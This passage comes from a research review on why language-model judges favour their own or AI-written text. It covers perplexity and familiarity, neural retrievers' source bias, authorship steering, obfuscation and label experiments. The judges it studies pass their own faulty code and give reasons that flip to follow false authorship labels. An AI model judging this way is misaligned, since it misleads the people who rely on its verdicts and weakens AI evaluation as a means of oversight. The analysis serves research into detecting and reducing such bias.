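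Of these results, the programming one is the main evidence against familiarity as the only cause. The medical ratio is barely above 1, and no self-preference remained on the instruction-following test. The programming result could also have other explanations. A judge's own code may still be more predictable than other code in the same quarter, since each quarter covers a range of perplexities. The analysis also did not control for how hard each model's mistakes are to spot.

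Yang and colleagues' equal-quality comparisons are a more serious problem for the theory, because nine of 20 models favoured other models' answers. If familiarity were the main influence, nearly all 20 should have favoured their own. Familiarity may still contribute to every judge's preference, but other influences must be stronger in many judges.

### A similar preference in search engines

Search engines provide a test of familiarity in much simpler systems. Many use a neural retriever, a fairly small model that has no assistant persona, follows no instructions and writes no text. It turns the query and each document into a list of numbers called a vector. It then scores each document by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and ranks the highest scores first.

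Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, tested whether retrievers favour AI text over human text with the same content. They had Llama 2 rewrite each of 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages. Because the rewriting was meant to preserve the meaning, they treated each new version as relevant to the same queries as the original.

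When the retrievers searched only the human versions or only the AI versions, they did about equally well. One retriever, TAS-B, put a relevant abstract first for 52.7% of queries in the human collection and 50.7% in the AI collection. When Dai and colleagues mixed the two collections, the retrievers tended to rank the AI versions higher, which the researchers named source bias. The bias was even stronger in re-rankers, the slower models that some search engines use to reorder the first results.

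*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) later repeated the test but reused the original figures for BERM. The table shows how often each retriever ranked a relevant passage first, depending on whether a person or a language model wrote that version.

| Retriever | Abstracts: human | Abstracts: AI | Wikipedia: human | Wikipedia: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
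| ANCE | 15.3% | 24.7% | 22.2% | 29.1% |
| BERM | 16.3% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 31.6% |
| TAS-B | 20.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 27.6% |
| Contriever | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |

When the first result was relevant, it was the AI version 52% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a retriever with no preference. The chat models tested by Laurito and colleagues had a stronger preference, choosing papers with GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but both found a preference for AI-written text. A system can therefore favour AI-written text without any idea of itself as an AI. This makes the chat models' preference alone poor evidence of group identification, though they may favour AI text for a different reason than the retrievers do.

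Dai and colleagues suggested that AI text is easier for retrievers to process. In their analysis, the rewritten passages had more focused meanings, less irrelevant variation and lower perplexity.

### Does low perplexity cause the higher ranking?

Wang and colleagues tried to show that perplexity itself was responsible. They first had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures gave more predictable text, and human annotators found few differences in quality between the versions. The retriever ANCE gave higher average scores to the more predictable versions. Across the temperature settings, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in all three collections tested. But averaging removes most of the variation between documents, so the correlation doesn't show that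 perplexity has a large effect on any single document's score. Temperature may also change other features of the wording.

They then used a statistical method called two-stage regression, which works as follows:

1. Predict each document's perplexity only from whether a person or an AI wrote it.
2. Measure how the retriever's scores change with this predicted perplexity.

The first step is meant to remove differences in content that affect both perplexity and relevance. Wang and colleagues tested six retrievers on three collections. The estimated effect was negative in 16 of the 18 cases, meaning that lower perplexity went with higher scores, and 10 of these results were statistically significant. They describe the effect as relatively weak, but a small difference in score can still determine which of two nearly identical passages ranks higher.

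This method works only if AI authorship affects the score through perplexity and in no other way. With just two sources, the estimate comes down to a simple fraction:

effect of perplexity = (average AI score − average human score) / (average AI perplexity − average human perplexity)

Suppose AI versions score 0.3 points higher and have a perplexity 10 points lower. The estimated effect is then −0.03 per point of perplexity. The estimate would be the same if perplexity had no effect on the retriever's scores and the AI versions scored higher because they were shorter, more formal or better organised. Treating the estimate as the effect of perplexity therefore assumes what the regression is supposed to show, that lower perplexity causes the higher scores.

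Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Developers usually build a retriever from a language model that has learned to fill in missing words, and then train it to match queries with documents. Let L₁ be the error in filling in words, L₂ the error in matching, and d the numbers that represent the document. Under certain simplifying conditions, they prove that

∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d

Here K contains only positive numbers, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. So changing any one entry of d in the direction that makes the document more predictable also raises its relevance score. The proof replaces part of the model with a simpler linear version. It also assumes that training for search doesn't change how the model's internal numbers correspond to words, which may not hold in practice.

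Finally, they tested a correction, which subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each score:

corrected score = original score − (effect of perplexity × document's perplexity)

Since the effect is usually negative, this raises the scores of less predictable documents. The researchers estimated the effect from only 128 examples for each retriever. The table shows the results for two retrievers. Zero means no preference, and negative numbers mean a preference for AI text.

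| Collection | TAS-B before | TAS-B after | ANCE before | ANCE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web search | −49.2 | −10.0 | −21.0 | 35.0 |
| Covid-19 research | −73.4 | −37.4 | −33.6 | −1.9 |
| Scientific papers | −1.9 | 23.5 | −1.6 | 26.3 |

The correction reduced search accuracy only slightly, usually by less than two points. But its success doesn't show that perplexity causes the bias, since a bonus for any feature more common in human text would raise the ranking of human documents. The results for scientific papers are evidence against a fixed effect of perplexity. The correction changed those rankings a lot, so the AI and human versions must have differed considerably in perplexity, yet the retrievers had hardly favoured the AI versions before it was applied.

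### What retrievers learn from relevance labels

If retrievers inherit the bias from language modelling, as the mathematical argument implies, the bias should be present before they learn to search from labelled examples. Xion and Nejdl tested this by comparing retrievers at different stages of training. Many developers train retrievers on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages marked as relevant. The table shows the share of Contriever's relevant first results that were AI versions, calculated from the same kind of results as before.

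| Contriever's training | Abstracts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | 45% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 56% | 56% |
| Human versions of the test collection | 54% | 26% |
| AI versions of the test collection | 64% | 62% |

Before training with relevance labels, Contriever slightly favoured human text. Other retrievers at this stage had strong preferences that depended on the collection. E5, for example, favoured the AI versions of the abstracts but the human versions of the Wikipedia passages.

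After training on MS MARCO, the four retrievers favoured AI text in seven of eight tests. But in three of the tests the training weakened or reversed an existing preference for AI text, which contradicts Xion and Nejdl's claim that it consistently shifts rankings towards AI text. Two of the retrievers also became much worse at searching, so their results are weak evidence. The change in Contriever is better evidence because Contriever still searched well after the training.

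Huang and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text in all 14 collections, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight had mixed preferences. One of them, SimCSE, favoured human text in 13 collections. After the researchers trained it on MS MARCO, it favoured AI text in 13 and showed no preference in the other.

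They propose that the retrievers learn a misleading shortcut. Passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more predictable, and to use slightly more specific words, than the rest of the collection. AI rewriting changes human text in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to associate this kind of writing with relevance will therefore score AI versions higher, even though it learned from human-written passages. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents? (2026)* makes a similar argument about retrievers' preference for fluent, formal and Wikipedia-like text, and links this preference to relevant documents becoming harder to find.

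Huang and colleagues tested the shortcut by changing the irrelevant passages used in training. One version used passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, so the relevant and irrelevant passages were similar in style. AI text then made up 51% of the top five results, weighted towards higher ranks, compared with 55% when the irrelevant passages came from the wider collection. This supports the shortcut but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of irrelevant passages differed in difficulty as well as style, and the first set also made the retrievers less accurate.

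A second test changed the vectors instead of the training. When an AI rewrote different passages, their vectors moved in a similar direction, which was also close to the direction from irrelevant to relevant passages. Removing the component along the rewriting direction from every vector reduced the average bias by 33% to 90%, depending on the retriever. This usually reduced bias towards text by a newer Qwen model too, although the researchers had found the direction using text by Llama 2.

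Both re-examinations found that perplexity predicted the rankings poorly. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, Huang and colleagues found correlations between perplexity and score of only −0.02 to −0.03, so perplexity accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. This understates its possible importance, because most documents in such a large set differ in topic, which affects the score far more than style does.

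Xion and Nejdl compared the human and AI versions of the same passage. They measured perplexity with the retriever's own encoder, the part that turns text into numbers, after adding back the component that predicts words. If retrievers favoured predictable text, the version with lower perplexity should usually have scored higher, but it did so about half the time or less. For Contriever on the abstracts, the figure was 42% before training on MS MARCO and 46% after. The added component may not have fitted the retrained encoder well, which would make the perplexities unreliable. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that retrievers favour AI text because it is predictable.

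The search evidence therefore supports a learned preference for a certain kind of polished writing more than familiarity as the explanation. Chat models could acquire a similar preference because developers train them on ratings of answers, and fluent, well-organised answers may get higher ratings. A model used as a judge could then learn to treat fluency as a sign of quality, as retrievers learn to treat it as a sign of relevance. The search experiments make this plausible but don't test it.

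### How to separate familiarity from polish

Low perplexity often goes with clear sentences, common words and conventional structure. Longer answers can also have lower perplexity, since their later words can be predicted from more context. Any of these could be why a judge prefers an answer. *Beyond the Surface* rewrote both answers in one style, but this doesn't identify the cause, because rewriting can change perplexity, clarity and quality at once.

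One way to separate familiarity from polish is to compare two judges that find different texts predictable, since familiarity depends on the reader and polish does not. If familiarity matters, each judge's verdicts should follow its own perplexity more closely than the other judge's. If only polish matters, either judge's perplexity should predict the verdicts about equally well. The test would need pairs of texts that the two judges' perplexities rank differently, and these may be hard to find when the models have similar training.

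A stronger experiment would keep the texts the same and vary how familiar they are to the judge. Researchers could write the same articles in two equally good styles, then train one copy of a judge to predict text in the first style and another copy to predict text in the second. Both copies would then compare the same new pairs of articles, with one article in each style. If each copy favoured the style it was trained on, neither length nor clarity could explain the difference, because both copies would have judged the same pairs.

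Contriever's results on Wikipedia come close to this design. Among cases where the first result was relevant, it ranked the AI version first in 26% after training on human versions and in 62% after training on AI versions. But that training marked passages in one style as the right answers, so Contriever learned to associate the style with relevance as well as becoming familiar with it. The new experiment would have to train the copies without ratings or relevance labels. If one style were human and the other an AI's, the experiment would also test AI-AI bias directly, because the familiarity explanation predicts that the copy trained on the human style would come to favour human writing.

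## Self-recognition as an explanation

If judges favour their own text because they recognise it, training a judge to identify its own text should strengthen its self-preference, and disguising who wrote the text should weaken it. Recognition here means only that a model correctly answers questions about who wrote a text, which doesn't require self-awareness.

### The news-summary experiments

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, the paper that proposed the self-recognition hypothesis, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. Each model summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which it had written and which it preferred. The self-recognition and self-preference scores are the average probability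 that the model gave to its own summary across both orders of presentation, so 0.5 is chance.

They also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles from one collection to answer the authorship question, then tested them on other articles from both collections. As a control, they trained the same models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels.

| Model | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
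|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5, trained to recognise its XSUM summaries | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5, trained to recognise its CNN summaries | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5, trained to count vowels in CNN summaries | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Before the extra training, only GPT-4 recognised its own summaries well, and it also had the strongest self-preference. After the training, GPT-3.5's recognition and self-preference rose together, even on the collection it had not trained on. Llama 2 improved less reliably. The paper reports that both models reached over 90% accuracy, but Llama 2's scores after the full training ranged from 0.45 to 0.79.

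The researchers argued that recognition causes self-preference, but accepted that they had not proved it. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training, which counts against the possibility that the trained models recognised their summaries only because these had improved. Models trained on unrelated tasks fell on the same straight line as the others, with higher self-preference accompanying higher recognition, so the pattern was not limited to the recognition training.

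Recognition and preference scores could also rise together without recognition influencing preference. Training GPT-3.5 on one of the unrelated tasks, picking the summary with more vowels, changed its answers about authorship and quality by almost the same amount. All the prompts had a similar layout and required the answer "1" or "2", so the model had probably started to answer every such question by the same rule. Similarly, a model trained to pick its own summary when asked which one it wrote may keep picking it when asked which one is better.

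The untrained models give another reason to doubt that self-recognition explains self-preference. For each model, the researchers measured the correlation between its confidence that it had written a summary and its confidence that the summary was better. The correlation was 0.73 on XSUM and 0.50 on CNN for Llama 2, compared with 0.41 and 0.37 for GPT-3.5. Llama 2 could not recognise its own summaries, so its correlation must have had some other cause. There may also be little self-preference to explain on these tasks, because it disappeared for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for judging error.

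### How well do newer models recognise their own text?

Other tests have given conflicting results. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, because the models picked the answer they thought best, whoever had written it. This would reverse the hypothesis, since the models would be claiming text as their own because they preferred it. Laine and colleagues found that some models could identify their own text more often than chance and others could not.

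*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 texts of about 500 words, including stories, explanations and opinion pieces. Every model then read all 2,000 texts one at a time and said whether it had written each one. Average accuracy was 82% for the short texts and 72% for the long ones, below the 90% a model would get by always answering "no".

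In a second task, the models chose the author from a list of all ten models. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. For the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, some models associated good writing with the companies that make GPT and Claude models. GPT-5 wrote in one case that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea", and in another that GPT-5 could not be the author because OpenAI had not released it yet.

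These results show that models rarely give correct answers about authorship, but those answers may understate how well models can distinguish their own text. When GPT-4 judged single news summaries in the earlier experiment, it denied writing almost all of them, yet it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own summaries than for other authors'. Accuracy based on yes-or-no answers doesn't capture this difference. Bai and colleagues also never showed models two texts side by side. Many judges compare texts this way, and it makes recognition easier.

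Llama 3.1 70B did much better on single texts in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026). On average, it gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own one-sentence summaries and close to zero for summaries by people, though the test used only about 30 of each kind. Recognition therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, the type of text and the question, and a judge may not be able to recognise its own text in the setting where it shows self-preference.

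### An internal signal for "I wrote this"

Researchers can also look for self-recognition inside a model. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. If these numbers change in a consistent way when the model reads its own text, researchers call that change a direction. They can then add or subtract the direction while the model runs, which is called steering, to test whether it affects the model's answers.

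Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, applied this method to a small chat model from Meta. Shown one text at a time, the model told its own writing from human writing in three of four collections, with 57% to 66% accuracy. The researchers took 290 pairs of texts whose authors the model had identified correctly, each pair with one text by the model and one by a person. They calculated the average difference in the model's activations between the two kinds of text, and removed the parts linked to merely producing words such as "yes" or "me".

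Adding this direction could make the model essentially always say that it had written a text, even a human one. Subtracting it made the model deny authorship just as reliably. The direction also worked when the researchers added it only to the text being read, not to the answer. Adding it did not make the model say "yes" more often to an unrelated question about people's names, so it does more than push the model to agree.

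This is good evidence that the model has an internal signal for authorship. It doesn't show that the signal affects judgements of quality, because the experiment changed only the model's statements about authors.

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, applied steering to self-preference itself. Llama 3.1 8B compared its summaries of 1,000 XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's, and three unrelated models decided which summary was better. The researchers looked for directions that separated biased votes from unbiased ones, and found one by averaging activations, as in the authorship study, and another by optimisation, adjusting the direction step by step until it changed the biased votes. The table shows the share of votes that changed when the judge wasn't told who wrote each summary, along with the result of ordinary further training.

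| Method | Unearned votes for itself | Earned votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction from averages | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Direction from optimisation | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

An ideal correction would change all the votes in the first column and none in the other two. The direction from averages reversed nearly all the judge's votes for itself, whether or not it deserved them, but left most of its votes for GPT-3.5 unchanged. It seems to push the judge away from its own summaries without making it fairer. Further training removed only half of the undeserved votes but changed far fewer of the correct ones.

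The steering results suggest that the model internally distinguishes its own summaries from GPT-3.5's, and that this affects its votes. This could be recognition or a response to style, because Barzdukas and colleagues derived the directions from votes about quality. A more direct test would be to add the authorship direction to one of two summaries and ask the model which is better. If recognition causes self-preference, the model should start to favour that summary, even if a person wrote it.

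### Disguising the author

Another approach is to change the text so that the judge no longer recognises it as its own. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used 2,086 multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and explained its choice. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's, in both orders, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order. They concentrated on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In these cases, the correlation between a judge identifying an answer as its own and voting for it was 0.63.

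An unrelated model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. After this change, the judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the right answer more often. The table gives the results for four judges from a follow-up test.

| Judge | Recognition of its own answers | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 26.8% → 33.5% |
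| Kimi K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 28.8% → 32.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 28.3% → 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 60.6% → 63.9% |

The synonyms could have lowered self-preference by making the judge's answer worse. To test this, Mahbub and Feng hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the change. The reviewers found no difference in quality. The researchers also found that the new words affected a judge's votes much more when the altered answer was its own than when it was comparing two other models' answers.

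Even so, the results for the four judges fit the hypothesis poorly. Mistral Small almost never recognised its own answers, yet it voted for them in 73% of the cases where they were wrong. It also improved most after the change, although its recognition could hardly fall further. Recognition could not account for many of its wrong votes, though judging error could. In a test by Roytburg and colleagues on the same kind of questions, only one of three judges favoured its own wrong answers more than other models' wrong answers.

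Familiarity could also explain why the synonyms affected the judge's own answers more. Programs that detect AI-written text rely on small changes raising a model's perplexity more on its own text than on other text. Mahbub and Feng chose synonym replacement for this reason. Replacing two words in a judge's answer therefore makes the answer less predictable to that judge as well as harder to recognise, and either change could reduce the votes it gets.

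A second disguise had the opposite effect. The judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Although this should have made recognition harder, the judges identified their original answers more often and voted for their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng suggest that without a difference in style, the judges picked the answer they agreed with. If so, a judge may identify an answer as its own because the answer reaches the conclusion the judge would reach. Agreement would then raise both recognition and self-preference, and could produce much of the 0.63 correlation between them without either causing the other.

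To compare the influence of style and agreement, Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations, so that the judge saw its own wrong option with the other model's explanation and the right option with an explanation it had written itself. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the right option. Mahbub and Feng interpret this as the judges preferring their own writing, but another possible reason is that stronger models write more convincing explanations.

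The researchers repeated the experiment with computer code, rewriting the judge's solution in a different style without changing its output. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty code with correct code by GPT-3.5, the rewriting raised the share of correct verdicts from 23% to 55%. The rate at which Llama recognised its own code stayed at about 14%. These percentages come from few cases, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the rewriting improved the verdicts by hiding who wrote the code.

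### When a judge thinks it wrote the answer

Pombal and colleagues left the answers unchanged and asked each of nine open-weight judges whether it had written each one. They then split the answers each judge had written by whether the judge identified them as its own, and recalculated the self-preference ratio for each group. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Task | Judge says it wrote the answer | Judge says it did not |
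|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 1.01 | 0.78 |

Among the ordinary judging tasks, programming gives the clearest evidence for the hypothesis. When judges recognised faulty code as their own, they passed it nearly twice as often as other models' faulty code, but when they didn't recognise it, they passed it less often than other models'. The difference on the instruction-following test is small and could be due to chance. On the medical conversations, recognised answers got almost no advantage.

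The judges might also have claimed the code as their own because it looked correct, and passed it for the same reason. The 1.88 would then reflect how convincing the faulty code looked. It could help to check how judges treat faulty code that other models wrote but they claimed as their own. If a judge is as lenient towards that code as towards the faulty code it correctly claimed, then its belief about the author, or the look of the code, matters more than who actually wrote it.

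### Is recognition a form of familiarity?

A model might recognise its own text because that text is easy for it to predict. The self-recognition and familiarity explanations would then describe two stages of one process.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models process their own text differently from other models' text. Five chat models from different companies answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy, meaning it was less uncertain about the next word, when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, it appeared only after the model was trained as a chat assistant.

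G. then tested whether this uncertainty predicts what a model says about authorship. Llama 3.1 70B wrote summaries in 22 roles, such as librarian, pirate and Shakespeare. It then returned to its normal role as an assistant and judged whether it had written them. For each role, the study calculated

uncertainty gap = H(assistant reading the summary) − H(role reading the summary)

where H is the average entropy across the words of the summary. If the assistant's entropy is 1.5 and the pirate's is 0.9, for example, the gap is 0.6. A large gap means that the assistant finds the text much harder to predict than the role that wrote it. The larger the gap, the less likely the model was to claim the summary, with a correlation of −0.81. It gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries but only 0.05 for the pirate's, although it had written both.

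But predictability can't be the only clue. The same model labelled famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence as not its own, although it had nearly memorised them and found them very easy to predict. It had presumably also learned who wrote them. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, the smaller Llama 3 8B hardly used predictability. Its own text had much lower perplexity than human text, but the correlation between perplexity and its answers was never above 0.16 and was often in the wrong direction. It would usually have done better by choosing the more predictable text.

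A model can also respond to its own text without being able to identify it. G. and Lindsey found that models can say when someone else has inserted words into their response, but that they use a different internal mechanism for this than for the drop in uncertainty. The judges in *Preference Leakage* favoured answers by models trained on the judges' output even though they could not identify those answers. Familiarity could therefore affect a verdict directly, with recognition as a separate result.

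Steering could test whether a judge favours familiar text because it recognises the text as its own or because familiarity affects its preference directly. In the first case, subtracting the authorship direction should remove the preference. In the second, the judge should stop claiming to have written the text but still favour it.

### From recognising itself to recognising AI text

Self-recognition could explain why a judge prefers its own answer to another model's, but not why GPT-4 would prefer a product description by an unrelated AI to one by a person, since GPT-4 wrote neither. For recognition to explain that preference, GPT-4 would have to recognise AI-written text in general or mistake the other AI's text for its own.

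Several results suggest that models distinguish AI text from human text more easily than they distinguish their own text from that of other AIs. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 8B's texts were often longer than the alternatives and that the model used length as a clue. When they cut all the texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its own texts from human ones, but could barely distinguish them from those of other chat models. In the original news-summary experiments, all three models also distinguished their own summaries from human ones more easily than from those of other models.

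GPT-4's answers about single XSUM summaries show the same pattern. The researchers took its confidence that it had written its own summary and its confidence that it had written the alternative, then divided the first by the sum of both, so a score of 0.5 means the two were equal. GPT-4 scored 0.71 against human summaries, 0.64 against Llama 2's, 0.56 against Claude 2's and 0.53 against GPT-3.5's.

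A model that claims to have written a text may therefore be judging little more than whether it would write something similar. Llama 3.1 70B denied writing its own pirate-style summaries but confidently claimed summaries by its base model, the version before training as an assistant. A judge that responds this way could mistake an unrelated AI's text for its own, and its self-preference would then extend to AI text in general. This would fit Żatuchin's finding that judges preferred AI-written descriptions to human ones but hardly favoured their own over those by other AIs. It fits less well with the results of Bai and colleagues, where most models denied writing nearly everything, including other AIs' texts.

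These experiments asked models only whether they had written a text themselves, not whether an AI or a person had written it. Human text may have stood out because it was rougher or followed different conventions. The human CNN summaries, for example, are strings of clipped headlines. A fairer test would compare human texts with texts of the same content and length by AI systems unrelated to the judge, and would include polished human prose and deliberately rough AI prose. Researchers would ask the judge which texts came from an AI and, in a separate prompt, which were better.

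If recognising AI text causes AI-AI bias, the judge should favour the texts it classifies as AI-written, including human texts that it misclassifies. This result would not show that recognition causes the bias, because features that make a text seem AI-written could also make it seem better. The programming test has the same problem. Tests that name the author avoid it.

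## What changes when the model is told who wrote the text

Labels are the clearest available test of whether the stated author affects a judge's scores, because they change who is said to have written a text without changing the text itself. Suppose a judge gives a story 5 points when the prompt attributes it to a person and 4 when the prompt attributes it to a language model. The story's quality, predictability and style can't explain the difference, because they are the same both times.

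A label effect alone doesn't show whether they favour a group or treat the author as a clue to quality.

### Literary passages under true and false names

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story in 99 different styles. For *The human-authorship halo*, Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plain opening version in each of those styles. Judges saw the two passages for each style side by side and chose the one that matched it better.

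The researchers ran this comparison with 556 people and 13 models under three conditions. In the blind condition, the passages were labelled only A and B. In the second, the labels correctly credited one passage to Queneau and the translator and the other to GPT-4. In the third, the researchers swapped these credits. Each person saw only one condition, so nobody could notice the labels changing. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage.

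| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |

Without labels, the models had no preference. True labels lowered GPT-4's share by about 20 points, and swapped labels raised it by about 15. All 13 models favoured whichever passage was labelled as human-written, each more strongly than people did on average. This preference was weakest in Llama 4 Maverick and strongest in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

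Queneau is a celebrated author, so the original labels might have tested a preference for fame as well as for human authorship. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with two other sets of labels. One set used the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The other gave the AI more prestige by using "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". Both produced a shift of about the same size towards the human label. If some models knew Queneau's text from training, that should have weakened the effect of the labels, because they would have recognised the text under any label.

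GPT-4 wrote all the AI passages in that experiment, and its writing might have been unusually easy to disparage. In a larger experiment, 14 models each wrote all 30 versions and judged every model's versions against Queneau's, making 17,596 valid choices in total. The judges chose the AI passages 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels, a difference of 25.8 points between true and swapped labels. Every judge favoured the human label overall, but the effect ranged from 70 points towards the human label to 6.7 points towards the AI label, depending on the combination of judge and writer.

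### Reasons that follow the label

The models also wrote a short explanation of each choice. This gave Haverals and Martin 5,846 cases in which the same judge discussed the same two passages under true and swapped labels. The judge changed its choice in 32.5% of them. In 96% of those changes, it used at least one criterion to support one passage under the true labels and the other under the swapped labels.

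The Cockney version is an extreme example of the labels' effect. Queneau's translator spelled out the accent phonetically, while GPT-4 mostly added slang words. The models chose GPT-4's passage 9 times out of 39 with true labels and 35 times out of 39 with swapped labels. With true labels, one model praised the translator's "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent". With swapped labels, another called the phonetic spelling "nearly incomprehensible".

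Another exercise bans the letter "e", an easy rule to check. The human version follows it, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time with the true label and 64% when the label attributed it to a person. People chose it less often with the false label, 18% of the time compared with 39%. Each percentage is based on fewer than 40 choices, so they are imprecise. Language models are poor at tasks that involve single letters, and GPT-4o-mini praised GPT-4's version for leaving out every "e". The models may have relied on the label because they couldn't detect the mistakes.

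The label affected arguments about clarity much less than arguments about some other criteria. When judges discussed rule-following or word choice under both sets of labels, the argument switched to favouring the other passage about 30% of the time, compared with 9% for clarity. Queneau's experiments can be hard to read, and a judge that finds a passage hard to read seems to say so whoever the label names. Judges give these explanations after choosing, so the explanations show how a judge justifies its verdict but are weaker evidence of how it reached one.

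### "Your own selection"

The Queneau labels identified text as AI or human, while Chae and colleagues labelled it as either the judge's own work or another AI's. Their ten judges included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026.

The judges scored lists of story constraints. The constraints came from a fixed pool of 200 sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style. Each model made 30 lists, each time picking 20 sentences as the most useful for writing one story. Since every list drew on the same ready-made sentences, no judge could favour its own prose. The choices still differed enough between models for a simple classifier to identify the right model for 51% of the lists, compared with 10% by chance.

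The judges first scored all 300 lists blind, from 1 to 7, on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Seven of the ten gave their own lists a higher average than other models' lists. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's lists highly too. To allow for such differences, the researchers fitted an equation much like the one Żatuchin used for the product, paper and film tests:

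score = average + strictness of the judge + quality of the model's lists + quality of this list + β × [the judge made the list]

The remaining self-preference, β, was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave at least 81% of their scores on each quality at two neighbouring points of the scale. Leaving out judges after seeing their scores can bias a result, but when the researchers kept all ten and let β differ between judges, its average was again not reliably different from zero. The small opposite effect on originality also disappeared in that analysis. β varied widely between judges (standard deviation 0.41), so some may still favour their own lists while others mark them down.

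The labelled experiment varied the real author and the stated author separately, in a two-by-two design. For each judge, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of lists, one by the judge and one by another model. The judge had given the two lists in each pair almost equal scores when it wasn't told who wrote them. It then scored the lists one at a time, each three times with a prompt calling it "your own selection" and three times with a prompt attributing it to "another language model". The table gives the average scores.

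| Real author | Prompt says "your own selection" | Prompt says "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The two effects follow from the four averages:

effect of the label = [(4.92 − 4.50) + (4.91 − 4.48)] / 2 ≈ 0.43

effect of the real author = [(4.92 − 4.91) + (4.50 − 4.48)] / 2 ≈ 0.02

The real author was bound to have little effect, because the researchers had matched the lists on their blind scores. More importantly, the label moved the scores by the same amount in both rows, so a false claim of authorship had as much effect as a true one. Familiarity can't explain the label's effect, since each list was equally familiar under both labels.

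All ten judges scored work labelled "your own selection" above work labelled "another language model". Compared with their blind scores, six gave higher scores when told the work was their own and lower scores when told it was another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores in both cases, but by less when told the work was its own.

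The judge might also give its own list a high score to be consistent with an earlier choice, rather than out of favouritism. The prompt said that the author had chosen these sentences earlier "as most useful" for writing a story, so a judge told that it is the author is also told that it has already approved the list. Researchers could test this by telling the judge that it had drawn its list at random, which would keep the authorship and remove the earlier approval.

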